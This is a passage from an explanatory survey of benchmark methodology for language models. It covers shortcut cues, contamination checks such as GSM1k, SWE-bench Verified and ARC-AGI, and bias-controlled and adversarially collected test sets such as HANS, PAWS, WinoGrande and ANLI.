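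These results are the strongest evidence in the study, but they are less certain than their consistency suggests. DeepSeek's difference without nouns is about 4 points of accuracy, or six or seven items. All eight models also answered the same items, so their results are not independent, and a few odd items could have moved every model in the same direction.

Most items had only one annotator, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, so cues were not the only difference between the two styles.

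The new items that two language models wrote when told to imitate MNLI also apparently exaggerate its cues. The classifier given only sentence B scored 65.5% on these MNLI-style items, 54.3% on MNLI itself and 41.9% on the cue-free items.

Another problem with the reversal is that deleting *not* removes the cue but also changes what the sentence means. If only nouns and verbs remain, the committee pair becomes "committee approved budget debate" and "committee did approve budget". A careful reader would now answer entailment, so a model that compares the sentences properly would fail too.

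Of the MNLI-style contradictions, 39% contain a negation word, compared with none of the cue-free ones. If a third of the items are contradictions, keeping only nouns and verbs removes a negation from about 13% of the MNLI-style set. Accuracy on the two styles then differs by about 6 to 14 points, so the resulting change in meaning could account for much of the reversal. The reversal shows that the function words matter, but not whether the models use them as a shortcut.

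### When the model already knows the answer

BioASQ contains biomedical questions, each with passages of evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took 1,519 of its yes/no questions and damaged the evidence but not the questions. Models often defaulted to *yes* when the evidence was damaged. The researchers therefore used AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher *yes* score to a question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no. A model that guesses scores 0.5, whichever answer it defaults to.

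Without any evidence, five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance AUC on BioASQ. On MNLI, they kept 26–51% when given only sentence B. Cues in the questions probably don't explain the BioASQ result, because a classifier trained on the words of the questions got 64.5% of the test questions right, slightly below the 64.9% for always giving the most common answer.

The researchers also found no sign of memorisation on BioASQ's factoid questions, whose answers are names or short phrases. Without the evidence passages, models kept about as much of their score on questions newer than their training data as on older ones. The most likely remaining explanation is biomedical knowledge. A model that has learned whether a drug treats a disease can answer without the passage, even if the question is new.

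Deleting function words from the evidence also had little effect on BioASQ. With only nouns and verbs left, the models kept 83–96% on BioASQ but 38–47% on MNLI, which would be expected if they barely relied on the BioASQ passages.

A model's prior knowledge is useful to someone who wants medical questions answered, but a developer who wants to know whether the model reads documents has to rule it out. A good BioASQ score is weak evidence that the model could find the dates and amounts in an insurer's letters, which it could not have learned in training. To test for reading, the developer could change the passage so that it supports a different answer and tell the model to answer from the passage alone.

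### From damaged items to intact ones

A model that gets 73% of items right without nouns may still use the nouns when they are present, just as a model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question. Scores on the intact items are better evidence of what the models rely on. All eight models scored 93–98% on the intact cue-free items and 98–100% on the intact MNLI-style items, so they can evidently draw the inference without the best-known cues. Each model scored between 0.8 and 5 points lower without those cues, and part of that small drop may come from other differences between the two styles.

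This doesn't show that the models ignore the cues in MNLI. Most cue-free items contain no misleading cue, so a model can do well on them and still rely on *not* whenever it appears. The fresh items are also easy, and a model may use a cue mainly when it is unsure. To support claim (b), that a model does not rely on a named cue, a developer still needs intact items on which the cue points to the wrong answer.

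Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that models' robustness to damaged input on familiar NLI benchmarks reflects dataset shortcuts more than memorisation. The evidence supports this well for the fresh items and for the open-weight models that did best on damaged MNLI. The cause of the other models' scores on MNLI itself is less certain.

### Rewriting a published test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) used a new set of problems, GSM1k, to look for contamination from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own problems. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

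GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and changed the names and numbers to produce 50 variants of each, or 5,000 in all. It tested 25 models and reported that accuracy fell consistently, which it interpreted as a sign of limited reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of these models. They did not treat the 50 variants of a problem as independent evidence, because a model that finds one template hard will probably struggle with most of its variants. In this analysis, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

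The variants also contained larger numbers than the original problems, and this difference accounted for half of the remaining significant results. A model that multiplies 18 by 7 correctly but gets 84 by 37 wrong may not have memorised the original problem, so its lower score on the variants may reflect only weak arithmetic.

*MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that all the newer models it tested still lost some accuracy on such rewritten problems. But given the re-evaluation by Długosz and colleagues, a drop counts as evidence only after a significance test and a check on the size of the numbers.

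The GSM-Symbolic study also found that adding a single irrelevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 100 problems and changes them in seven ways, each at increasing strength. The stronger models largely withstood changes in format and wording. Only GPT-4o-mini collapsed under added distracting context.

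Some ways of scoring variants lower the result even without memorisation. *VAR-MATH* (2025) rewrites competition problems and uses both a strict score, which counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every variant, and a loose score, which gives partial credit. A model with a steady 90% chance of solving each of five variants would solve all five only 59% of the time, so the loose score is better for detecting contamination. On that score, Qwen2.5-MATH-7B still fell by 38.5% on problems from the 2023 AMC competition.

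Rewriting the names and numbers also leaves many shortcuts in place. If a template reads "A bakery fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each. How many rolls is that?", the rule "multiply the two numbers" solves every variant. The rule fails if the bakery then sells 8 rolls and the question asks how many are left, but that question needs a different template. A test made from the original templates would rule out memorisation without revealing that the model uses the rule.

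*A2RBench* (2026), a set of automatically generated reasoning puzzles, provides a real example of this. GPT-5 scored 38.9% on the original puzzles and 39.0% on new versions of them. But on tasks that use symbols, its accuracy fell by 17.7 points when the researchers replaced familiar symbols with others, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 4.6 points. More versions with the same symbols would not have exposed this dependence on familiar symbols.

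### A public test with public answers

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix bugs in real software, using 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code, and its fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The projects and their original fixes are public, and model developers use much of this material for training.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave two reasons for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark. One was a review in which experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Some tests rejected working fixes because they required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

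The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per problem, varying the prompts to draw out anything they had memorised. All three reproduced the original fixes or exact details of some problems, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identifier.

The two faults interact because memorisation helps most on the least fair problems. If a test requires a name that the bug report doesn't mention, even an excellent programmer will usually fail, while a model that has memorised the original fix can pass. OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff had judged almost impossible.

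In one of these problems, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the software had probably gained this parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who had read the release notes might know that too, so the model may have been drawing on useful knowledge rather than recalling a test item. This example is therefore weaker evidence of memorisation than the reproduced fixes.

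OpenAI reports examples of memorisation and says that models that have seen the problems are more likely to succeed, but it doesn't estimate how many points memorisation added to any model's score. The flawed tests may have lowered scores. The audit implies about 82 bad problems, or 16% of the benchmark, at a time when the best model failed on 19%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

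### Keeping the test secret

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps some test items private. If a model has memorised the public items, it should do worse on private ones of equal difficulty. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found drops of 10–20% from public to private sets, but only 13 of 66 papers reported both scores.

Even that comparison can mix several causes. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses to test models over the internet. In the semi-private run, the system could not use tools and the model provider's service was unstable, and either could explain the 3-point gap.

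A small gap doesn't rule out shortcuts either. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can have a model generate huge numbers of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. The model may then do well on private puzzles it has never seen, because it has practised on almost every kind. This is again a shared bias, since whatever works on the public puzzles also works on the private ones.

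The foundation believes that this has happened to the first two versions of ARC-AGI. It cites a Gemini 3 model that used ARC's number code for colours, although the prompt included neither the code nor the benchmark's name. This suggests that the model had trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much the training raised its score.

ARC-AGI-3 therefore uses private games designed to differ from the public ones. A model has to discover the rules and goal of each game by playing it on a grid of coloured squares. The benchmark has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games. To check that two games are different enough, the developers test whether a single program for both would be less than half as long as two separate programs.

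Researchers built a harness, the software that passes information between a model and a game, with three of the public games in mind. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, up from 0%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore warns against using public scores to measure progress.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on the 25 public games. It says contamination is possible because two of the models came out after the games.

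The best model scored 0.50% on the semi-private games when the benchmark was released in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that that model's best scores were 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, which is how OpenAI designed Astra to work. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. The 99.9% score came from a lower reasoning setting.

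Both harnesses used the same secret games, so neither memorised items nor shortcuts in the games explain the difference between the scores. Much of Astra's loss under the Standard harness seems to come from having to work from its own notes. The scoring adds to the loss, because a model that takes twice as many moves as the human reference gets only 25% for a level. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the games.

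OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the 99.9% figure as evidence that the model "saturates" the benchmark. That claim is fair for a product that comes with the same memory features. The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models under identical conditions. A developer who reports either figure should name the harness.

Astra almost certainly did not memorise the private games, though there is a small risk that some leaked through the semi-private tests. Its score on them is much better evidence of adaptation than a high score on the public games would be. But the same studio made all the games, and they share some conventions. Each starts with an easy level that introduces the controls, the rules stay fixed, and there is always a goal that a person can reach. A model could learn these conventions from the public games and rely on them in every private one. We would need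 a different test to see how it copes when the rules change halfway through or the task has no solution.

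## Building test sets that remove or reverse a bias

New or secret items protect a test against memorisation, but a shortcut still works on them if they contain the same cue. In a bias-controlled test set, a named cue no longer predicts the answer, or predicts the wrong one. Researchers build such sets by writing new items or editing existing ones so that the shortcut fails, or by making the cue equally common across the possible answers. They can also delete the items that a simple classifier solves, without having to name a cue.

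### Items on which the shortcut fails

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* introduced HANS, a challenge set for natural language inference. It targets the word-overlap rule (entailment if A contains all the words of B) and two narrower versions of it. One applies when B is an unbroken stretch of A, the other when B is a complete phrase or clause of A. The researchers built the set as follows:

1. For each rule, write five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one.
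2. Fill each template 1,000 times from a fixed vocabulary, in which nearly every noun makes sense with every verb.
3. Merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailment", because the difference between them is often unclear for these pairs.

Half of the 30,000 pairs break a rule, for example:

> A: The doctors visited the lawyer.
> B: The lawyer visited the doctors.

The researchers tested BERT and three other models trained on MNLI. All four were nearly always right on examples where the rules give the correct answer, but mostly scored below 10% on examples where the rules give the wrong one, when guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object.

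HANS was also harder for people than MNLI. Crowdworkers got 76% of a sample right, compared with 92% on MNLI in another study. But they did about as well when the answer was entailment (75%) as when it was not (77%), so difficulty alone can't explain the models' lopsided errors.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) did something similar for paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. In Quora Question Pairs, a standard dataset, about 1,000 pairs consist of exactly the same words, and 80% of these are paraphrases. To break the link between shared words and shared meaning, Zhang and colleagues made new pairs. They swapped words of the same kind within a sentence and kept only the results that a language model rated as fluent. They also translated sentences into German and back, which tends to change the word order but not the meaning. Five people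 then judged each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed.

One of the swapped pairs is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", which are not paraphrases. BERT, trained on the Quora pairs, scored 90.5% on the ordinary test and 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would have scored almost as high on them.

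Results like these are strong evidence against claim (b), that a model does not rely on a named cue. A high score supports the claim that a model does not rely on word overlap, but only for the kinds of sentence in the set. Neither set is a sample of deployment data, so neither supports claim (a) by itself. A travel company might still care whether its model confuses flights from New York to Florida with flights from Florida to New York.

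The scores are now out of date. The newer models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested did well on fresh cue-free pairs, but few of those pairs contain a misleading cue. A developer still has to test a 2026 model on pairs that do, like the one about the doctors and the lawyer.

### Editing an item until its answer changes

Templates produce many similar sentences. A contrast set instead starts from real test items and changes each one slightly. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made such sets for ten datasets:

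1. List the abilities that the dataset should test.
2. Take an item from the test set and edit it by hand, usually so that the right answer changes. Don't choose edits by looking at a model's mistakes.
3. Count the group as solved only if the model gets the original and every edited version right.

MATRES, a dataset about the order of events, includes the sentence "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut." The selection came before the progression, but replacing *once* with *before* reverses the order.

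Requiring a model to get the whole group right makes it harder to succeed by ignoring the edit. A model that gives the same answer to both versions of this item scores 50% on individual versions but 0% on groups. The table shows some results for strong models of the time.

| Dataset | Task | Original items (%) | Edited items (%) | Whole group right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
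| BoolQ | yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES | which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| NLVR2 | is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English | which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The model scored low on UD English. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with *with* belongs to *talks*, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to *demanded*. The model seldom got both sentences in such a pair right, apparently because it had a fixed preference for one of the two words and hardly used the rest of the phrase.

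The last column is not comparable across datasets because the groups differ in size. IMDb has one edited version per review, while BoolQ has almost five per question. A model that is right on 90% of items, with its mistakes spread at random, would get every item right in 81% of pairs but only 53% of groups of six.

Edited items may also be harder. When the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb but by 6.8 on Quoref, a reading test where the model had lost 15.1. Some of the model's loss on Quoref may therefore be due to the edited items being harder.

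Contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", in the researchers' words. A failure caused by a shortcut refutes claim (c), that the model relies on no shortcut at all, but success can't prove that claim.

Another kind of counterfactual pair changes only the cue and leaves the right answer alone. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, give the example of a model that guesses a person's occupation from a biography. An editing model changes the names and pronouns from one gender to another and keeps everything about the job. If $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities that the model gives an occupation before and after the edit, the effect of the cue is

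$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}.$$

If the model gives *nurse* a probability of 80% for a biography with female pronouns and 50% for the same biography with male pronouns, then $d$ is about 1.4. If the biography contained much clearer evidence of nursing, the same $d$ might only lower the probability from 98% to 92%, and the model's answer would not change. Measuring $d$ therefore reveals reliance on pronouns that accuracy could miss, and it doesn't require knowing the right answers. Matton and colleagues average $d$ over many texts, but positive and negative effects could cancel out, so the individual values are worth examining too.

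They use this mainly to decide how to reduce the cue's effect, which they do by averaging a model's predictions over the edited versions. In tests with six language models on two text-classification benchmarks, their method often came close to models fine-tuned on data in which the cue was balanced. The edits themselves provide the evidence for claim (b). But the edits work only for cues that can be changed without changing the answer, so they can't be used on *not* in the committee example.

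### Crossing the cue with the answer

For a cue like *not*, a developer can write items for every combination of cue and answer. The committee example needs four pairs:

| | Sentence B contains *not* | Sentence B does not contain *not* |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A: The committee approved the budget. B: The committee did not approve the budget. | A: The committee rejected the budget. B: The committee approved the budget. |
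| Entailment | A: The committee rejected the budget. B: The committee did not approve the budget. | A: The committee approved the budget. B: The committee approved the budget. |

When the four cells contain equal numbers of examples, the word *not* no longer predicts the answer. In this example, neither sentence predicts the answer alone, because each version of A and each version of B appears once with each answer. A real test set would need many such groups, with less obvious wording than the identical sentences in the last cell.

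In this example with invented figures, a model has the following accuracies, and an ordinary test set of 1,000 items contains far more negated contradictions than negated entailments.

| Cell | Accuracy | Items in the ordinary test | Items in the balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *not*, contradiction | 98% | 300 | 250 |
| *not*, entailment | 40% | 20 | 250 |
| no *not*, contradiction | 90% | 180 | 250 |
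| no *not*, entailment | 96% | 500 | 250 |
| **All items** | | **94.4%** | **81%** |

The failure barely lowers the ordinary average because only 20 items are in the weak cell. The balanced average drops to 81%, but someone who saw only that figure might think the model was moderately good at everything, so the developer has to report the results for all four cells.

The four cells also help separate reliance on *not* from a general preference for one answer. When the right answer is entailment, the model answers contradiction on 60% of items with *not* and 4% of items without it. When the right answer is contradiction, the figures are 98% and 90%. So *not* raises the rate of contradiction answers by 56 points in the first case and 8 in the second, an average of 32. A model with only a general preference for contradiction would give that answer about equally often with and without *not*.

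HANS alone doesn't allow this comparison, because all the words of B occur in A in every pair. A model that always answered entailment would get the same pattern of scores as one that relied on word overlap. The four models scored well on MNLI, so they weren't always answering entailment, but a developer who has only HANS scores for a new model would also need to test it on some pairs without the overlap.

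A balanced design supports claim (b) more directly than the other constructions in this section, provided the items in the four cells are about equally hard. It doesn't estimate accuracy in deployment. If only 2% of the insurer's letters fall in the weak cell, the ordinary average is closer to the accuracy the insurer will see.

### Removing items that a simple classifier solves

The methods described so far require researchers to know the cue. WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, uses a filter that doesn't require this. It is modeled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 problems that experts wrote in pairs. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", *it* means the trophy. Replacing *large* with *small* makes *it* mean the suitcase.

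Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, paid crowdworkers to write such twins, with a blank in place of the pronoun. After other workers had checked them, about 53,000 questions remained. The researchers then applied a filter called AFLite:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, discard those, and use the model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 simple linear classifiers to predict the answers from these numbers, each on 10,000 questions drawn at random.
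3. For each question, find the share of classifiers that got it right, counting only those that had not trained on it.
4. Delete the 500 questions with the highest shares, as long as each share is at least 75%.
5. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions qualify or fewer than 10,000 are left.

This left 12,282 questions. In one of them, Robert wakes up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, and the model has to say who had *less* time to get ready for school. People got 94.0% of WinoGrande right, and the best model got 79.1%.

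AFLite deleted a pair of sentences in which a monkey loves some balls and ignores some blocks because he finds them *exciting* in one sentence and *dull* in the other. A model can match the pleasant word to the toy he loves and the unpleasant word to the toy he ignores. Counting words would not easily reveal this bias, because either toy could be the answer to *exciting* in another sentence. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), a follow-up, claims that AFLite can remove examples with previously unknown biases, whereas the earlier methods it discusses target known ones.

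But a question can be easy for a linear classifier without being biased. If RoBERTa's embeddings already capture the relevant knowledge, the filter removes questions the model would have answered for a good reason. And because the filter used RoBERTa, which was then the best model on the test, the remaining questions may be harder for RoBERTa than for other models.

Deleting single questions also breaks up twins, which were meant to stop a model from using word associations. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the remaining questions have lost their twin. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half, and adds that many of these questions don't meet the requirements for a Winograd schema.

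WinoGrande did not stay difficult for long. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* gives a score of 91.2% for a model called UNICORN, "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". GPT-4 later scored 87.5% after seeing a few examples, according to Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*. They rewrote the questions in WinoGrande's validation set so that the blank came at the end, and removed 82 faulty ones. All ten models they tested did worse on the new wording:

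| Model | WinoGrande (%) | Rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78 | 70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 68 |
| OPT 66B | 69 | 58 |
| OPT 6.7B | 66 | 54 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so OPT 6.7B lost three quarters of its advantage over chance. Gevers and colleagues found that memorisation had little effect and concluded that WinoGrande scores overstate models' reasoning ability.

Some of the drop may also come from a change in how they scored the answers. For the original questions, they filled in each option and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the words *after* it. For the rewritten ones, they compared the probabilities of the options themselves, which puts a long or rare option at a disadvantage. Scoring both versions the same way would be fairer. These models also date from 2022 to 2024, so the size of the drop may not apply to newer ones.

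Since AFLite doesn't identify specific cues, a high score on a filtered set can't support claim (b) for any particular cue. The score gives limited support to claim (c), because it shows that the model can do well without the patterns that the filter could find. Filtering makes the set less like ordinary text, so the score is a poor estimate for claim (a).

### Should any single word predict the answer?

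Balancing *not* in an inference test seems reasonable, but it is less obvious what to do about *amazing* in film reviews. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that the same principle applies. Understanding language means combining many pieces, each of which says little about the meaning of the whole. A review can contain *amazing* and still be negative, for instance because of a negation or sarcasm. So in a test of understanding, no single feature should predict the answer. With two possible answers, this means

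$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$$

for every answer $y$ and every simple feature $x_i$, such as the presence of a word. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. For such a task, any correlation between one word and the answer is spurious, even if it is common in real text.

They then model how human bias creates such correlations. Suppose a person thinks of reviews containing *amazing*, half of them positive, but discards each negative one with probability $r$. The share of positive reviews among those that remain is

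$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the share is 67%, and collecting more reviews in the same way won't bring it down. More data only makes the bias easier to detect. To test for it, one compares the observed share $\hat p$ with the unbiased share $p_0$:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of times the word occurs. The researchers test all 28,000 words in SNLI and use a strict threshold to allow for chance findings, which works out at a $z$ of about 5. With two equally likely answers, a word that occurs 100 times would pass this threshold at a share of 75%, and one that occurs 10,000 times at only 52.5%.

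The test therefore finds many weak correlations that a ranking by strength would miss, including ones for ordinary words such as *for* and *to*. But a high $z$ doesn't mean that the word helps a model much. To check whether models pick up these correlations, the researchers gave the models single words as input. A model trained on SNLI assigned the associated answer a probability 8 to 15 points higher for words with a high $z$ than for words with a low one. On RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference was 2 points. The researchers acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in a sentence.

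The word *amazing* does carry information, which is an obvious objection to removing its correlation with positive reviews. Someone who reads half a review and finds that word would sensibly bet that the review is positive. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues reply that the correlation is useful if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately, but that a test has to control for it if the goal is to find out whether a machine understands how people express sentiment.

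This reply works, but it turns the argument into a rule for designing tests and makes it less convincing as an account of language. If a word is sometimes misleading, it shouldn't settle the answer alone, but it doesn't follow that the word should point to each answer exactly half the time. The researchers themselves note an exception in their data on which word a phrase belongs to. After *have* and a noun, a phrase beginning with *of* almost never belongs to *have*, so the correlation reflects English grammar rather than an accident of data collection.

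They also concede that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. A test that balances every individual word can still leave pairs of words predictive, and no test can balance every combination, because some combination has to determine the answer. Anyone who uses the principle therefore has to decide which features a competent reader could rely on.

A balanced test can underestimate how well a model will work for the insurer. Suppose *refund* nearly always marks a complaint in the insurer's letters. A model that uses the word would do much worse on a test set where half the letters containing *refund* are not complaints than it would in use. That test would be useful if the insurer expected the link between the word and complaints to change.

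### What the controls miss and what they add

HANS controls for word overlap but not for every other cue that a model might use in the same sentences. PAWS checks whether a model wrongly accepts sentences as paraphrases when they contain the same words. It doesn't check whether the model wrongly rejects paraphrases that share few words. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) set out to collect paraphrases of that kind. A developer needs both kinds of sentence pair to test reliance on word overlap in both directions. Finding cues that nobody has identified requires other methods.

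Editing a biased dataset can leave the old cue in place. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues show, under assumptions they call very strong, that edits remove a word's link to the answer in practice only if they change the answer about half the time. Suppose 80% of questions containing *ever* have the answer *yes*, and the editor leaves *ever* in. The share of edited questions with the answer *yes* stays at 80% if the edits never change the answer, falls to 50% if they change it half the time, and falls to 20% if they always change it.

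The edited BoolQ questions came fairly close to this, with a median of 43% for individual words, and nearly all the words lost their detectable link to the answer. In the IMDb set, every edit changed the answer, yet the links between words and answers looked much the same as before, probably because the editors also changed the words that signalled the answer. In one review, "copious" jokes became "hilarious" and the verdict changed from negative to positive. A model that merely counts pleasant and unpleasant words could get both versions right. This may partly explain why BERT solved 77.8% of the IMDb groups, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues took as a sign that models already handled the task relatively well.

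Edits meant to change only the cue can also change how fluent the text is. Matton and colleagues point out that an editing model may need a small substitution for one version and a longer or less fluent rewrite for another. The tested model may then react to the awkward wording instead of the cue.

Templates produce some sentences that people rarely write, such as "The judge by the actor stopped the banker" in HANS. They are also easy to learn. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to MNLI's training data, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score hardly changed. But when they left out from training the pairs in which a passive sentence entails an active one, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer", BERT scored 0% on those pairs. It had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one learned from the other pairs, which was to answer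 "not entailment" when the first sentence was passive.

Training on PAWS pairs has a similar effect. BERT's score on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 85.0% after it was trained on about 12,000 of them as well as the ordinary Quora pairs. In a smaller model, DIIN, the gain partly carried over to other text. On PAWS pairs made from Wikipedia, DIIN's score for ranking paraphrases above other pairs was 46.0 out of 100 with no PAWS training, 70.5 after training on the Quora-based pairs, and 92.9 after training on the Wikipedia-based ones. Training on the Quora-based pairs therefore gave about half the gain of training on the Wikipedia-based ones.

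HANS, PAWS and the contrast sets have been public for years, so a current model may have trained on them or on similar items. A developer who wants to test a 2026 model for reliance on word overlap should therefore write sentence patterns that HANS doesn't contain, rather than just putting new names and verbs into the old templates.

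## Collecting test items that a model gets wrong

A researcher usually has to know the cue to build a bias-controlled test set. Adversarial data collection, which means writing or keeping test items because a particular model gets them wrong, doesn't require this knowledge. People search for anything that makes the model fail, and they may find a shortcut that nobody had thought of. This method has produced some very hard tests, but scores on them are difficult to interpret.

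### How an item gets into the set

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A writer sees a passage and writes a question about it. In natural language inference, the writer sees sentence A and a label, and writes a sentence B to fit the label.
2. A model, the target, answers immediately.
3. If the target is right, the writer tries again. If it is wrong, the item goes on to the next step.
4. Other people check the answer, and the item joins the test set if enough of them agree with the writer.

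Suppose the target model relies on the shortcut "if B contains *not*, answer contradiction". A writer gets sentence A, "The committee rejected the budget", and has to write a sentence B that A entails. The target correctly labels her first attempt, "The committee turned down the budget". It labels her second, "The committee did not approve the budget", a contradiction, so that pair goes to the checkers. She did not need to know about the shortcut to find an item on which it fails.

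### Two test sets that start from SQuAD

Adversarial SQuAD and AdversarialQA are easy to confuse. The first adds sentences to the passages of existing SQuAD questions, while the second consists of new questions.

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) describes how Adversarial SQuAD was made. A program changed some of a question's words and turned the result into a statement with a fake answer. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the real answer. For "When did the Corrin bridge open?", the sentence added to the passage might be "The Dallow bridge opened in 1957."

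In the main version, the program tries up to five such sentences on a model and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. The average F1 of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because choosing the worst of several answers selects for random mistakes. When the program used one sentence chosen at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the models still lost about 29. This is good evidence that the models relied on matching words.

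Jia and Liang always put the distracting sentence at the end of the passage, so a model trained on these passages could use its position as a cue. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that a model retrained on such passages failed when the distracting sentence came first.

AdversarialQA follows the four-step procedure. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers try to write questions that BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa would get wrong, and collected 12,000 questions for each model. The crowdworkers succeeded in 59% of their attempts against BiDAF and 44% against RoBERTa. A test question stayed in the set only if at least one of three other people gave an answer that matched the writer's.

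Models got less help from word overlap in the new questions. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the questions written against RoBERTa. This is consistent with what Mikula and colleagues found, that a model trained on AdversarialQA relied less on SQuAD's shortcuts. But the new questions were also harder for people, whose F1 was 78.5 on the questions written against BiDAF and 73.7 on those written against RoBERTa.

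### Three rounds of ANLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used the procedure in three rounds to build the dataset ANLI. The first target was BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI. For each later round, they trained stronger RoBERTa models on data that included the earlier rounds. They switched between several copies at random so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of one. The third round also added news, fiction and other kinds of text to the Wikipedia passages.

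| Round | Target | Apparent mistakes (% of attempts) | Mistakes confirmed by other people (%) | Average tries per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7 | 18.3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 17.5 | 8.6 | 6.4 |

Collecting items that a model gets wrong also collects items with wrong labels, because a correct answer to such an item is marked as a mistake. In rounds 2 and 3, other people confirmed only about half of the apparent mistakes. Without the fourth step, the rest would also have gone into the test sets.

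ANLI removed a bias that SNLI and MNLI share. A RoBERTa model trained on those two datasets and given only sentence B scored 62.0% on MNLI but 29.4–33.1% on the three ANLI rounds, where guessing gives 33%. ANLI is therefore a far better test than SNLI of whether a model trained on MNLI relies on cues in sentence B.

However, ANLI has cues of its own. When the training data included ANLI, a model that saw only sentence B scored 46.3% on round 2, while one that saw both sentences scored 48.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the test is so hard that leading models can't do better than a model that sees only sentence B. The small gap also means that the 48.9% score is hardly any evidence that the model compares the two sentences. Those models are old, but current ones also lose more accuracy on ANLI than on MNLI when researchers damage the text.

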